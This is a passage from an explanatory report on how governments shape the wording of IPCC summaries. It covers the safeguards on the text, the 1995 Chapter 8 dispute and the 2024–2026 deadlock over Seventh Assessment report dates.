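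Crippa and Bayer then asked whether a government's comments succeed more often as that percentage rises. They compared each government's success on passages with many authors from its own country to its success on passages with few. Comparing different countries would have been misleading, because a rich country with many scientists is likely to send better comments and also to supply more authors. They also accounted for some passages being easier to change than others.

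Each additional percentage point of home academics on a team was associated with a rise of about 0.7 points in a comment's chance of success. For the solar comment, the estimate implies a chance about nine points higher than if the team had included no American academics. In the paper's main example, the chance rises from 43% with no home academics to 63% when they make up about a third of the team, but few governments have a share close to that. The United States had more authors than any other country, but they were only 23 of the working group's 237. If American academics made up a tenth of the team on every passage, the estimate would imply about 38 extra successes among the country's 540 comments.

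The effect on deletions is weaker. The chance that a comment leads to a deletion rises from 4% to 8% over the same range, but this result is marginally significant and loses significance when Crippa and Bayer use a different statistical model.

Favoritism could explain the gap, but so could expertise. A country with strong solar research may supply both the energy chapter's authors and the officials who notice a confusing caption about solar power. The method accounts for the overall quality of each country's comments, but not for how that quality varies by topic. Crippa and Bayer also controlled for the comments' length, readability and vocabulary, but none of these shows whether a comment was right. The American comment was plainly right, and accepting it improved the summary.

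Authors' familiarity with their governments could also contribute. A participant in an IPCC report writes in Anthropology News that authors with good connections to policymakers at home help make the later approval easier. These authors may better understand what their officials are asking for. It is less likely that governments placed authors deliberately, since they did not comment more on the passages their own scientists wrote.

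Crippa and Bayer also ran an experiment that bears on these explanations. In late 2025 they asked past IPCC authors to judge invented comments on invented draft sentences, and 167 took part. About half of the comments, chosen at random, were labeled with the respondent's home country. Respondents were no more likely to accept these comments, and their acceptance rate was about five percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

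When only the country's name changed and the comment stayed the same, the favoritism disappeared. One would expect that result if the gap in the real data came from better comments. Crippa and Bayer prefer another explanation, though they acknowledge that they came up with it after seeing the results. Real authors decide in teams and can point to the full report to justify a change, while the respondents decided alone and may have wanted to look impartial. The experiment was too small to settle the matter, as they estimate it needed about 400 people.

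Crippa and Bayer explain why authors would favor a home government by pointing to careers rather than pressure. In the survey, 26% of authors named future academic or political appointments among their reasons for joining the IPCC, and 27% named the chance to shape research funding. Crippa and Bayer also argue that direct pressure should show up most among authors who work for governments. They group these authors with those from companies and other international organizations, and find no clear effect for the group. But the group's estimate of 0.5 points was close to the 0.7 for academics, and differed mainly in being less certain. The data are therefore consistent with a career motive but don't rule out pressure.

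### False statements, deletions and changes of emphasis

Government involvement could damage a summary by adding something false, removing something true or changing how much weight a true finding gets. The evidence on each differs a good deal.

None of these studies identifies a false statement that a government got into a summary. They weren't designed to find one, because they compare drafts with each other rather than with the scientific literature. Still, the report's authors are in the room and can object to wording that contradicts the chapters.

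Removal is easier to document, as the Berlin summary shows. But authors also cut text because it is repetitive or unclear, and neither Mach and colleagues nor Crippa and Bayer separates these cuts from political ones. Serious losses seem to be concentrated in a few passages. Stavins later objected that some of the press had turned his complaint about one section of the Berlin summary into an attack on the IPCC as a whole.

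Changes of emphasis are probably the most common kind and are the hardest to judge, because each version can be true. In 1995, government delegates and scientists argued for two days over whether people had an "appreciable" influence on the climate. According to *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*, which draws on the climate scientist Michael Mann's account, delegates from major oil exporters took part in the dispute, and the approved word was "discernible", which can describe even a small influence.

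A more recent example is the 2022 mitigation summary, whose draft included a headline statement that gains in energy efficiency had failed to make up for growing carbon dioxide emissions. Bayer and Crippa show that the summary's authors softened this statement after the written review and that it became softer still in the approval session. They also scored each paragraph's similarity to its first draft, where 1 means identical, and found an average of 0.51 after the review and 0.39 after the session. The score is based on changed characters, so rearranging a sentence can lower it much as weakening one does, but it does show that little of the original wording survived intact.

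A change of emphasis can later help someone make a false claim. The United Arab Emirates, which presided over the UN climate conference in December 2023, claimed there that there was "no science" behind the demand to phase out fossil fuels to keep warming below 1.5°C. Hai notes that the country could cite the IPCC's latest report in support, because the part on mitigation mentioned a phase-out only once, in passing. By his account, fossil fuel producers had successfully lobbied to remove other references.

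### Too cautious or too alarmist?

Critics disagree about which way government involvement pushes the summaries. Some think a text every government must accept will be too cautious. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, an article co-written by a lead author of an IPCC chapter on health, warns that authors may avoid clear statements after critical comments. The IPCC also has its own reason to prefer wording that nobody disputes, because, as Hulme explains in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, people see its authority as resting on a scientific consensus.

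Others think the reports lean toward advocacy. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, a scholarly article on environmental politics, describes the IPCC's message as "increasingly alarmist and unified". The Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, goes further in *The Hand of Government in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, accusing the reports of ignoring research that questions their conclusions and claiming that government officials, not scientists, write the summaries.

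Scientists draft the summaries and propose the revisions that governments then approve, so critics are wrong about who writes them. The charge that the message has become more alarming is harder to dismiss, but that change isn't by itself a sign of bias. The IPCC treated human influence on warming as uncertain in 1990 and called it "unequivocal" in 2021, after three decades of further research. To show advocacy, a critic would have to find summaries that went beyond the evidence available at the time.

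Critics who see too much caution mostly blame governments, while those who see advocacy mostly blame the selection of authors and their judgment. Both could be right if authors wrote drafts that were too strong and governments then weakened them. The studies of drafts can't detect this because they use the authors' version as the baseline. Crippa and Bayer say they treat the draft as a reasonable approximation of the pure science. If a draft overstated a finding, a government that softened it would be correcting the summary, but the study would count the change as political influence.

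Governments with an interest in stronger language can evidently influence a summary too. St. Kitts and Nevis, Jamaica and St. Lucia, small island states that climate change threatens directly, sent many comments on the 2022 draft. St. Lucia's comments succeeded at a high rate, although the country had few or no authors of its own.

The case for caution is stronger, but only on certain subjects. The clearest deletions and softening affected statements about which countries should cut emissions and what should happen to fossil fuels. On the physical science, the contested passages in the 2013 summary grew, and no study shows that governments weakened its main findings overall. A better test would use the chapters as the baseline, as Chan suggested. Experts would judge whether the draft or the approved summary represents the chapters more accurately, without knowing which version is which.

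## Which safeguards on the text have been shown to work?

The IPCC relies on eight main safeguards to keep political steering out of the wording of its reports. The best supported is the authors' power to reject wording that the chapters don't back up, which has held in several documented cases. Most of the others rest on sensible arguments but have had little testing, and none of the eight reliably prevents governments from deleting a true statement. This section starts with the rule on late changes to chapters, because such changes caused one of the IPCC's first big public disputes.

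### The 1995 dispute over Chapter 8

Chapter 8 of the Second Assessment's physical science report was about whether scientists could detect a change in the climate and attribute it to people. In July 1995, at a meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, its lead author, Ben Santer, presented new evidence to about six dozen climate scientists from many fields. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, describe hours of discussion that changed the chapter's wording but left its main conclusions largely intact. Hundreds more scientists reviewed two further drafts. Edwards and Schneider give the fullest account of the dispute over the chapter. It comes partly from one side, because Stephen Schneider took part in the meetings and later signed a public defense of Santer.

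The plenary met in Madrid on 27–29 November, with 96 governments present. Trenberth, in *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary*, recalls translation into six languages and working days that ended at about 8:30 p.m. Several governments, most of them oil exporters or developing countries, objected to the chapter's conclusions, and Kenya's delegate moved to drop the chapter. The chair sent the objectors to a drafting group with about half a dozen of the authors. Saudi Arabia had led the opposition but sent nobody to the group. When its delegates objected again to the revised text, the Kenyan delegate answered that he was his country's only representative and had still managed to attend the drafting group. He now thought the chapter was well written and wanted it in the report. Schneider, who had sat next to him and paraphrases him from memory, believes this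 speech stopped the opposition from spreading.

The Madrid meeting accepted the chapters and approved the summary, which concluded that "the balance of evidence" suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. In early December Santer revised Chapter 8 in consultation with its other authors. John Houghton, the working group's co-chair, had authorized the changes. Santer removed a "Concluding Summary" because no other chapter had one. The deleted sentences included one stating that no study had positively attributed all or part of the observed change to human causes. Nobody reviewed the new version. The full IPCC accepted the whole report in Rome later that month, and the printed volume was published on 14 May 1996, according to the Global Climate Coalition (1996).

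This coalition, a group of businesses that opposed immediate cuts in emissions, circulated a document in May titled "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'?" RealClimate, a climate science blog, summarizes the document as claiming that someone had purged all uncertainty from Chapter 8. The trade paper Energy Daily and The Washington Times repeated the charge within days. The most prominent attack came from Seitz (1996), a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, in *A Major Deception on Global Warming*, an opinion piece for The Wall Street Journal. He called the episode the most "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process" he had witnessed. According to Edwards and Schneider, Seitz had not attended the meetings and had not contacted Santer or anyone else at the IPCC before publishing.

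Santer had already answered the trade paper in RealClimate's *Reply to Energy Daily Article* (1996). He wrote that the changes responded to written comments from governments and other organizations in October and November, and to comments made in Madrid. Physics Today reported that he took full responsibility for the changes and denied that they had altered the chapter's tone or content. In a letter with 40 other scientists, Santer (1996) accused Seitz of trying to divert attention from the evidence. The IPCC's leaders added a quotation from the US government's own review, which had called it essential that the authors "be prevailed upon to modify their text" after the discussion in Madrid. The quotation helps Santer by showing that he had not acted on a whim, but it also shows a government pressing for changes to a chapter, the part of a report that governments are not supposed to negotiate.

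Edwards and Schneider checked the IPCC's 1993 rules and found that they neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance. Authors had to respond to comments, but no rule set when a chapter became final. The accusation that Santer broke the rules is therefore wrong, but so is his claim that the rules required the changes. No member government ever supported the complaint.

The charge that he purged the uncertainty is also wrong, because the published report discussed the doubts about attribution at length. A milder version of the charge is harder to dismiss. *Nature* judged the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but allowed that the changes might have produced "a subtle shift" toward the report's broad conclusions. *Hot Politics*, a later critique from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes the deletions as "more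 than minor clarifications". That seems fair for the deleted sentence about attribution. New evidence may have made the sentence out of date by December, but no reviewer had the chance to judge that.

### The rule on late changes

Edwards and Schneider concluded that the IPCC needed more explicit rules to protect itself from accusations of political capture. They did not want another approval stage, which they thought would add little to the science. The IPCC adopted new procedures in April 1999 and has amended them several times since. According to the IPCC, the current version allows authors to change an accepted chapter only to correct grammar, make minor edits or bring it into line with the summary. They must give governments a written list of the changes before the governments accept the summary.

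This settles the question that the old rules left open. A reviewer's request for greater clarity, which was Santer's main reason, would no longer justify a substantive change at that stage. Oddly, the only substantive changes still allowed are those that make the chapter consistent with the summary that governments have negotiated, which is closer to what his critics suspected him of. The protection therefore comes from the list, because anyone who has it can check whether a "consistency" change went further than the summary required.

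Only an argument supports this safeguard. None of the later disputes described above was about a hidden change to a chapter. The rule may have prevented such changes, or governments may have had little interest in making them because the summary has far more readers.

### Wording that the chapters don't support

Governments can propose any wording in an approval session, but the summary must stay consistent with the chapters, and the IPCC maintains that the authors' presence ensures this. Its formal procedures only recommend consulting the coordinating lead authors, but by custom the authors have more power. De Pryck finds that governments generally can't change a statement without the authors' consent unless they are willing to expose the IPCC to severe criticism.

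The authors used this power in Interlaken in 2023, when they turned down India's request to give a single atmospheric lifetime for carbon dioxide. Such refusals keep out claims that are wrong or that the literature can't support, but not vague ones, since a vaguer sentence is usually still consistent with the chapter. De Pryck also notes that authors come under strong pressure to accept compromises they dislike.

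Authors can also be too stubborn. The economics report of the Second Assessment used a statistical value of human life, which economists derive from what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death. The value was higher for rich countries than for poor ones because rich people can pay more. Developing countries refused to accept this, and Hughes reports that the summary needed an extra approval session. The authors were using a standard method, but the governments had good reason to object to a summary that appeared to value their citizens' lives less.

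The evidence that the authors' veto works comes from individual cases. Nobody has counted how many unsupported proposals authors reject in a session, or how many they let through when it runs late into the night.

The summary's references to chapter sections make the authors' judgment easier to check. They are meant to keep out claims that have no basis in the full report. They also constrain governments, because a delegation that wants a change has to argue from the assessment's contents or the rules of procedure. This favors countries with enough staff to search thousands of pages before the session.

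In Berlin in 2014, governments deleted the text on income groups along with the references to the underlying analysis. References help readers verify the sentences that remain in a summary, but they can't show what was removed. The case for this safeguard again rests mainly on reasoning rather than evidence, since none of the studies of drafts checked whether the references in approved summaries lead to passages that support the summaries' statements.

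Standard terms for confidence have had a clearer test. Under the procedures, authors should choose these terms mainly by the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "likely" at least 66%. The terms should stop governments from understating or overstating a finding.

Delegates had no such scale in 1995, so they had to bargain over whether to call the human influence "appreciable" or "discernible". The scale existed by 2007, when China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the "very likely" in the finding on human influence by cutting "very" or adding "increasingly". Cutting "very" would have lowered the stated probability, which requires evidence, and "increasingly" has no meaning on the scale. The published summary kept "very likely".

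The scale did not withstand political pressure everywhere that year. At the session on the impacts of climate change, an author reportedly walked out after Chinese and Saudi objections had lowered the level of certainty assigned to one statement. Hughes cautions that accounts of the incident differ. The evidence is therefore mixed, and the scale's terms seem to work only when the authors insist on them. They also do not protect against qualifications about scope, such as "unabated".

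### Review in the open

*Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* reports that the IPCC's assessment involved 782 authors, 66,000 articles and almost 200,000 review comments. The panel's rules give experts at least six weeks to review the first draft, unless the plenary decides otherwise, and require authors to describe competing views that have significant scientific support.

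The rounds of review are meant to catch mistakes and one-sided judgments before governments see the final draft. Publishing the comments and replies also deters authors from giving in to a government's bad request or brushing off a good objection, because there will be a record of it. However, the IPCC releases them only after the report is final, so they expose steering too late to stop it.

Review protected the figures on unburnable fossil fuel reserves, which OPEC tried and failed to have removed. But reviewers did not keep the wrong date for the Himalayan glaciers out of the 2007 report. After the InterAcademy Council's review, the IPCC revised its rules on the transparency of reviews in November 2011. The IPCC (2012) announced the following June that it had finished implementing the council's recommendations. This shows that the IPCC adopted the reforms, but not that they reduced errors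 or political influence.

Open review is one of the few safeguards that researchers have partly measured, which was possible only because the IPCC publishes the comments. Crippa and Bayer found that authors acted on 31% of governments' comments on the 2022 mitigation summary. This suggests that authors don't simply do as they are told, but it doesn't show whether they accepted the right comments. *Defogging Climate Change Communication* warns that review can also make authors too cautious. If an author weakens a sentence to avoid a comment, the published replies won't show it.

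Review editors are supposed to make sure that authors take reviewers' comments seriously. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, they also help to find reviewers and advise authors on contentious issues. An editor can't be an author or reviewer of the same material. This separation should help if an author with a stake in a chapter ignores an inconvenient comment, because someone else has to look at the reply.

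The editors are less independent than this suggests. One of them is normally a member of the working group's Bureau, which also selected the authors, and the authors keep final responsibility for the chapter. No documented case shows an editor stopping political steering, though an editor might have calmed the Chapter 8 dispute by matching each of Santer's deletions to the comment that prompted it. Researchers could look for such a case by sampling the published comments that challenged a chapter's conclusions and checking whether the authors gave real answers.

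### Ways to find what is missing

There is good evidence that the full report can preserve findings that governments remove from the summary. The income-group analysis cut from the summary in 2014 remained in the full report, as did the reserve figures cut in 2022. The IPCC acknowledges in its procedures that the length and technical detail of the chapters limit what a plenary can change.

There is only weak evidence that anyone will find material left in the full report. Edwards and Schneider expected few people outside the scientific community to read the more than 2,000 pages of the Second Assessment, and reports have not become shorter. De Pryck describes a proposal to give more prominence to the chapters and technical summaries, because governments are less likely to have toned them down. This would do more for journalists and officials who have time for a longer document than for a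 minister with one evening to prepare.

Outside observers also help by recording who asked for a change. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin names the countries that speak in plenary. Hughes used its records of the Sixth Assessment's three working group approvals to show that 29 governments and the European Union, each appearing more than 20 times, accounted for most of the activity. Without these records, Hai could not have mapped the alliances between governments, and nobody outside the room could have linked Saudi Arabia to the word "unabated".

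The record is a weak deterrent, though. Saudi Arabia kept asking for that word in a session it knew the Bulletin was covering. Governments seem to mind more when the summary itself names them.

The record also doesn't cover the contact groups and huddles. Stavins found that delegates were most open about their motives there, and Hughes quotes his description of them working "to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". The IPCC did let research observers into its lead author meetings for the first time during the Sixth Assessment. Those observers, O'Reilly and colleagues, had no official access to the groups writing the chapters and summaries, although some groups invited them in.

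Giving outsiders access can let in reporters who improve accountability by publishing what each country said, but also lobbyists who reduce it by supplying delegates with objections. In Madrid, Saudi delegates often raised objections soon after receiving notes from the Global Climate Coalition's representative, who was there as an observer. In the IPCC's early years, lobbyists could even propose wording themselves, until Houghton's working group asked them to leave the floor to governments.

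### How true statements disappear

The table compares the eight safeguards:

| Safeguard | Steering it should stop | Where it held | Where it fell short | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors can reject unsupported wording | False or unfounded claims | India's request on carbon dioxide's lifetime, 2023 | Berlin deletions, 2014 | Particular cases |
| References to the chapters | Claims with no basis | No clear case | Berlin, where the references went too | Argued |
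| Standard confidence terms | Unjustified doubt or certainty | "Very likely", 2007 | A finding on impacts, reportedly weakened in 2007 | Particular cases, mixed |
| Written lists of late changes | Quiet rewriting of chapters | No clear case | No clear case | Argued |
| Open review with published replies | One-sided drafts, hidden concessions | OPEC's request on fuel reserves | Himalayan glacier error | Partly measured |
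| Review editors | Authors ignoring valid comments | No clear case | No clear case | Argued |
| Publication of the full report | Suppression of findings | Berlin analysis, fuel reserve figures | Few people read it | Particular cases |
| Outside observers | Anonymous pressure | Plenary debates, by country | Contact groups and huddles | Measured as a record, unproven as a deterrent |

Most of these safeguards protect accuracy, but a summary can remain accurate after a deletion. Suppose a chapter has ten important findings and the draft summary reports all of them. If governments strike out the one that embarrasses them, the other nine are still true and consistent with the chapter, so the authors have no false sentence to reject. The IPCC also has a protocol for correcting errors in published reports, but it is hard to see what error there would be to correct here.

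In 2007 Houghton wrote that no changes to the summaries had been made "for political or ideological reasons". He may have been thinking of text that governments had added, but after Berlin nobody can make that claim about the text they have removed.

The consensus rule makes the problem worse. A sentence can pass only if no delegation objects, so a delegation that wants it removed can wait, while those defending it have to find new wording before the session ends. A determined minority can therefore often get a true statement removed, even though adding a false one would require everyone's agreement.

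The IPCC's principles offer the alternative of explaining differing views and recording them on request. The panel could make this the default. If governments had not agreed on a sentence by the deadline, the authors' version would stay, with a footnote naming the countries that objected. Saudi Arabia backed away from such a footnote in Madrid, which suggests that this would work against an isolated government. It might have failed in Berlin, where enough governments objected to share the embarrassment, and they could have held up the whole summary instead.

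Publishing a better baseline, the text as it stands when the session opens, would be easier. The rules cover the drafts sent out for formal review, but the authors revise the summary again after the last written comments, and the rules don't clearly require the IPCC to publish the revised version. Without it, outsiders can't reliably tell what governments cut in the session from what the authors had already cut. Mach and colleagues could separate the two for only one of the eight summaries they studied. Publishing the opening text would not prevent deletions, but it would let researchers count them in each session and ask the authors about them.

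### Should governments stop approving summaries?

Ending government approval of the summary would be the most direct way to stop governments from deleting text. They would still comment in writing, and the scientists would then publish the summary on their own authority.

The IPCC already has a procedure much like this for its Technical Papers, which draw on existing reports to cover particular topics. Governments review the drafts but don't approve them. The authors finish the text in consultation with the Bureau, which acts as an editorial board and can add a footnote giving a view that the paper doesn't adequately reflect. A summary also draws on an existing report, so the IPCC could probably use the same procedure for it.

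Many critics of approval want something less drastic. De Pryck describes proposals to give the chapters more prominence and to move the most controversial political questions into separate assessments, independent of the IPCC and of governments. Moving these questions would leave governments less to fight over in the summaries, but the summaries would then omit some of the questions that matter most to policy.

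Christopher Field and Vicente Barros, the co-chairs elected in 2008, defended approval sessions in 2015, saying that they "generate broadly shared ownership of scientific knowledge on climate change" (quoted in De Pryck). They considered this shared ownership a key source of the reports' influence. Field also told Inside Climate News that approval is the only place where scientists can "road test" their explanations on governments. Both men had led a working group through an approval session, so they knew the process well and had some reason to be proud of it. O'Reilly and colleagues, who had no such stake, also find that approval sometimes makes the text less clear but gives it an authority that helps international climate action proceed.

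The Kenyan delegate in Madrid best illustrates their argument. He arrived wanting to drop Chapter 8, questioned its authors for hours and ended by defending it against Saudi Arabia. A written review would hardly have changed his mind in the same way. Eight months later, the US official Tim Wirth quoted the Second Assessment at length when he announced that his government would support a binding emissions target. Edwards and Schneider add that nobody can know how much the report contributed to that decision.

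Neither episode shows that governments need the power to delete text. The Kenyan was persuaded because he could question the scientists, which he could also have done at a meeting where governments had no veto. Wirth might still have quoted the summary if governments had only reviewed it. Ownership is also worth less if a government gets it by removing the findings it would have found hardest to accept.

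Ending approval would have drawbacks even if Field and Barros overstate its benefits. A government that had no part in the final text could more easily dismiss it as the work of foreign academics. Governments would also still elect the Bureau and agree the outline, and those that wanted to steer a report would have more reason to do it at those stages, where there is often less to compare and no authors' draft to defend. The footnote default is therefore worth trying first, because it targets deletions and leaves the rest of the session unchanged.

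The Technical Papers could help test the ownership argument, because each carries a notice that the panel has not considered it for formal acceptance or approval. If governments relied on these papers in climate negotiations as readily as on approved summaries of the same findings, that would be evidence that approval adds less authority than its defenders believe.

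## What happens when governments cannot agree?

A footnote naming the objectors can settle a dispute over a sentence, but governments also disagree about when a report should appear. Since January 2024 the IPCC's members have failed at six meetings in a row to set dates for the three main reports of the Seventh Assessment. The IPCC elects its leaders by vote, but it seeks consensus on reports, dates and budgets. The consensus rule stops a large bloc from imposing its preferences on everyone else, but also lets a handful of governments block something that most members want.

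When governments cannot agree, an assessment body can record the objections and go ahead, publish the experts' report without a summary that governments have negotiated, or postpone the decision.

### Going ahead without full agreement

A government can formally state that it does not accept part of a text without blocking the whole. This statement, called a reservation, allows the text to go ahead on schedule. In 2014, for example, the IPCC published its full report on cutting emissions despite reservations or conditions from twelve governments.

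Allowing reservations means giving up unanimity. After twelve objections, the IPCC could no longer claim that every government stood behind the findings. Reservations can also make governments put less effort into negotiating, because a delegation that can let a text pass and disown the part it dislikes has less reason to work out wording everyone can accept.

Publishing without a negotiated summary protects the findings better, but it gives up the shared ownership that defenders of approval value. If the body does this only after talks have failed, a government that would rather have no summary than an unwelcome one also gains by making the talks fail. The experts could remove that incentive by announcing beforehand that they will publish their own summary if governments have not approved one by a set date.

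Neither method helps when governments disagree about whether a report should come out in 2028 or 2029. The report can include two views of a sentence, but it needs a single publication date.

### How the dates became a dispute

The Seventh Assessment cycle began in July 2023. At a meeting in Istanbul six months later, governments agreed to publish its final synthesis report in 2029 (Keating 2026, *Q&A*, Carbon Brief). They could not agree on when to publish the three working group reports that feed into it. Robert Vautard, a French co-chair of the working group on physical science, says that these timetables normally take minutes to approve.

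This one has taken years because of the global stocktake, a review every five years of the world's progress toward the goals of the Paris Agreement. The stocktake is meant to guide the next round of national emissions targets. The first ended in Dubai in 2023 and drew on the IPCC's Sixth Assessment. The second ends at the UN climate conference in late 2028, and the UN climate body has formally asked the IPCC to fit its work to that date.

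The IPCC foresaw this problem. Its assessments take six or seven years and the stocktake happens every five, so their schedules do not stay aligned. From 2017 the panel considered three remedies: a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update halfway, or the usual seven years with special reports written for the stocktake. The task group on the question ended "deadlocked", according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). Bomzan writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group whose account leans toward the slower timetable. The third remedy might have prevented much of the present dispute, but the panel planned only one special report for this cycle, on cities.

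In Istanbul, the United States, Jamaica, Grenada and other island nations wanted a shorter cycle with fewer reports. An Indian official, quoted anonymously in Hindustan Times' *Concerned over bid to rush IPCC report* (2024), said developed countries were trying to finish in less than five years at the expense of quality. The official predicted that a fast assessment would rest on research from rich countries, which "overwhelmingly ignore" equity and climate justice. By the same account, the IPCC's co-chairs had repeatedly told governments that they could speed up the reports only with compromises that would hurt developing countries.

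By the next meeting, in Sofia that summer, most governments wanted all three reports by mid-2028. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and South Africa opposed this with Kenya's backing, according to three people present, cited in *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk* (Civillini, 2024). To avoid a third failure, the co-chairs brought a proposal to Hangzhou in February 2025 under which governments would approve all three reports in 2028, according to Climate Analytics (2025), a climate research institute. The session ran more than a day over time and ended with permission for work to continue without a firm deadline, according to Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*.

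Governments agreed a similar stopgap for 2026 in Lima the following October. The provisional agenda for the Bangkok meeting in March 2026 omitted the timetable. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that, as a result, some members with little money stayed at home and others came without authority to negotiate. The stopgaps kept the authors working, but they also made it easier for governments to tolerate each failure to agree.

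### Four options in Addis Ababa

Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the dates by the end of 2026. The session in Addis Ababa on 12–16 October was the last scheduled chance to do so. Skea surveyed governments beforehand and brought a paper with three possible timetables. India complained that the paper named the options after their supposed backers, which it thought unfair to governments that had endorsed only parts of them. Antigua and Barbuda suggested a much faster schedule, with all three reports between February and April 2028.

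A contact group began work only on the second day and, by Bomzan's account, did not go past its allotted time until the day before the session was due to end. It came up with seven options and reduced them to four:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Reports ready before the stocktake ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
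| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Hardly anyone disputes the date of the report on physical science. Governments disagree about the dates of the other two, which deal with who suffers from climate change, who pays and who should cut emissions. The date of the report on cutting emissions differs by ten months between the first option and the third. Governments have been arguing about the timing for almost three years.

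By waiting, the 2028 camp has also lost the chance to have all three reports ready for the stocktake's technical phase, which ends in June 2028, before the final political decisions. Under all four options, the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions arrive after that. India pointed out that, according to Skea's own paper, publishing all three in time was no longer feasible. Under the fastest options, those two reports would therefore inform the closing negotiations but not the expert work that prepares them.

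Under Option 2, only the report on cutting emissions would miss the conference, by about three months, but it is the report that bears most directly on the targets the stocktake is supposed to strengthen.

The contact group did not get as far as choosing. Skea suspended the session on the Friday evening and called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). By then some delegates from developing countries and small island states had left to catch flights.

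### Obstruction, or a request for time?

The group of Least Developed Countries, which negotiates for the world's poorest states, wants the reports in time for the stocktake. Its chair, Adao Soares Barbosa, called the delay "a betrayal to vulnerable developing countries" (quoted in Down To Earth, *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time*, 2026). In an opinion article for the Turkish news site Bianet (2026), a scientist who has taken part in the IPCC for three decades accuses several governments of using the consensus rule as a "procedural brake". The scientist argues that these governments are protecting their interests, since Saudi Arabia and Russia sell fossil fuels, while India and China have large emissions and would face closer scrutiny in 2028 if the new findings were available.

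Interests don't predict every country's position, though. The same article argues that rich countries also gain from delay, because they could negotiate over climate aid without new figures on the cost of adapting. Yet the European Union has pressed for 2028.

On the other side, Joyce Kimutai, who represented Kenya in Sofia, told Civillini that its opposition was "absolutely not intended to frustrate the process". She expected a rushed report to be neither comprehensive nor robust. An observer in CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* says one practical reason for wanting more time is that, in a small government team, the same experts often have to write for the IPCC and review its drafts. Saudi Arabia argued in Addis Ababa that review periods would overlap and approval sessions would crowd together while the same officials were busy with the UN climate talks.

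Saudi Arabia also objected to a work plan "driven by the political priorities of a select group". The objection is partly right, because the panel has never agreed to tie its assessments to the stocktake. But choosing to publish after a negotiation is just as political as publishing before it.

The inclusion argument is stronger, but the countries with the fewest experts generally don't favor the later date. The Least Developed Countries as a group want 2028. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo, like Zambia, thought 2028 was workable with safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded eight countries as favoring 2029 for the last two reports: Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus. Five of them are major oil or gas exporters.

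This doesn't refute Kenya's argument. Diplomats may settle a group's position without asking the scientists who will have to do the reviewing, and poor countries have their own stake, because a new report on impacts could support their claims for money. Kenya also seems to want something different from the eight. Europa Press (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that at the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia opposed having the reports ready for the stocktake, while Kenya, with China's support, asked for more time and resources so that developing countries' scientists could take part. More funding could provide some of what Kenya wants, and that would not necessarily require a date in 2029.

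India's argument about research is harder to answer with money alone. Scientists in poorer countries need time to publish before an IPCC author can cite them. An extra nine or ten months would help with papers already under way, but is very little time to fund, carry out and publish new studies. The imbalance in the literature built up over decades, and a later deadline for one assessment would barely change it.

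The IPCC pays for one delegate from each developing country. Participants in Addis Ababa discussed paying for two, which could have helped to distinguish between the two explanations. The secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of completing the assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*, which relays reporting by Climate Home News. The proposal failed because the dispute over inclusion had left governments without an agreed budget or dates.

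Rich countries could offer to pay for the second delegate and for help with reviews if Saudi Arabia and India agreed to a date in 2028. If the two countries still refused, it would be hard to believe that capacity was their main concern. Rich countries' commitment to inclusion would look weak if they were unwilling to make the offer.

### The budget and the December session

The dispute over dates also put the IPCC's budget at risk, because the budget has to cover the year's planned meetings. Early in 2026, co-chairs of two working groups asked the panel's Executive Committee to assure them that they could keep planning a meeting of lead authors due in early 2027 and would have access to the money for it (IPCC, 2026). One suggestion was to bring the autumn plenary forward to early September. The plenary took place in October, after the United States, the panel's biggest funder, had left.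 It failed, and the panel had no budget for the following year.

Governments met again online from 1 December and finished early on 4 December. They agreed a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable until their next meeting in person, in Singapore in March 2027. Skea described the week as an encouraging sign of the IPCC's "resilience". Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Vautard as calling the IPCC's press release "misleading". He said the work could indeed continue, "but under very difficult conditions".

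His complaint makes sense given what the budget left out. UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч* (2026), again relaying Climate Home News, reports that governments postponed funding for some of the meetings needed to prepare the main reports because they still disagreed about when the reports should come out. Report authors have a budget for the year, but part of their schedule still depends on the argument in Singapore.

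In December, governments took three days to compromise on a budget, without which work would have faced a halt at the end of the month, hurting both camps. They did not agree on a timetable, and the resulting delay to the reports hurts only the countries that want them early. A consensus rule favors whichever side is harmed less by having no decision. By Skea's estimate, the chance of publishing everything in 2028 was gone by the end of the year. If he is right, the countries that wanted 2029 have largely got it without persuading anyone to accept their option.

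He may be too pessimistic. After Addis Ababa, nearly 120 of the assessment's 664 authors signed an open letter promising to keep up the pace, and the article in Bianet later put the number at more than 200. Two of the three working groups were already preparing their first drafts for review in October. If the drafts are on schedule in March, governments could still choose a date in 2028.

### What delay costs

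Delay has some advantages. The authors keep writing, nobody has cut a finding, and no government has been outvoted, which would have given it a reason to disown the result. If the summaries eventually pass, they will have the same approval as earlier ones.

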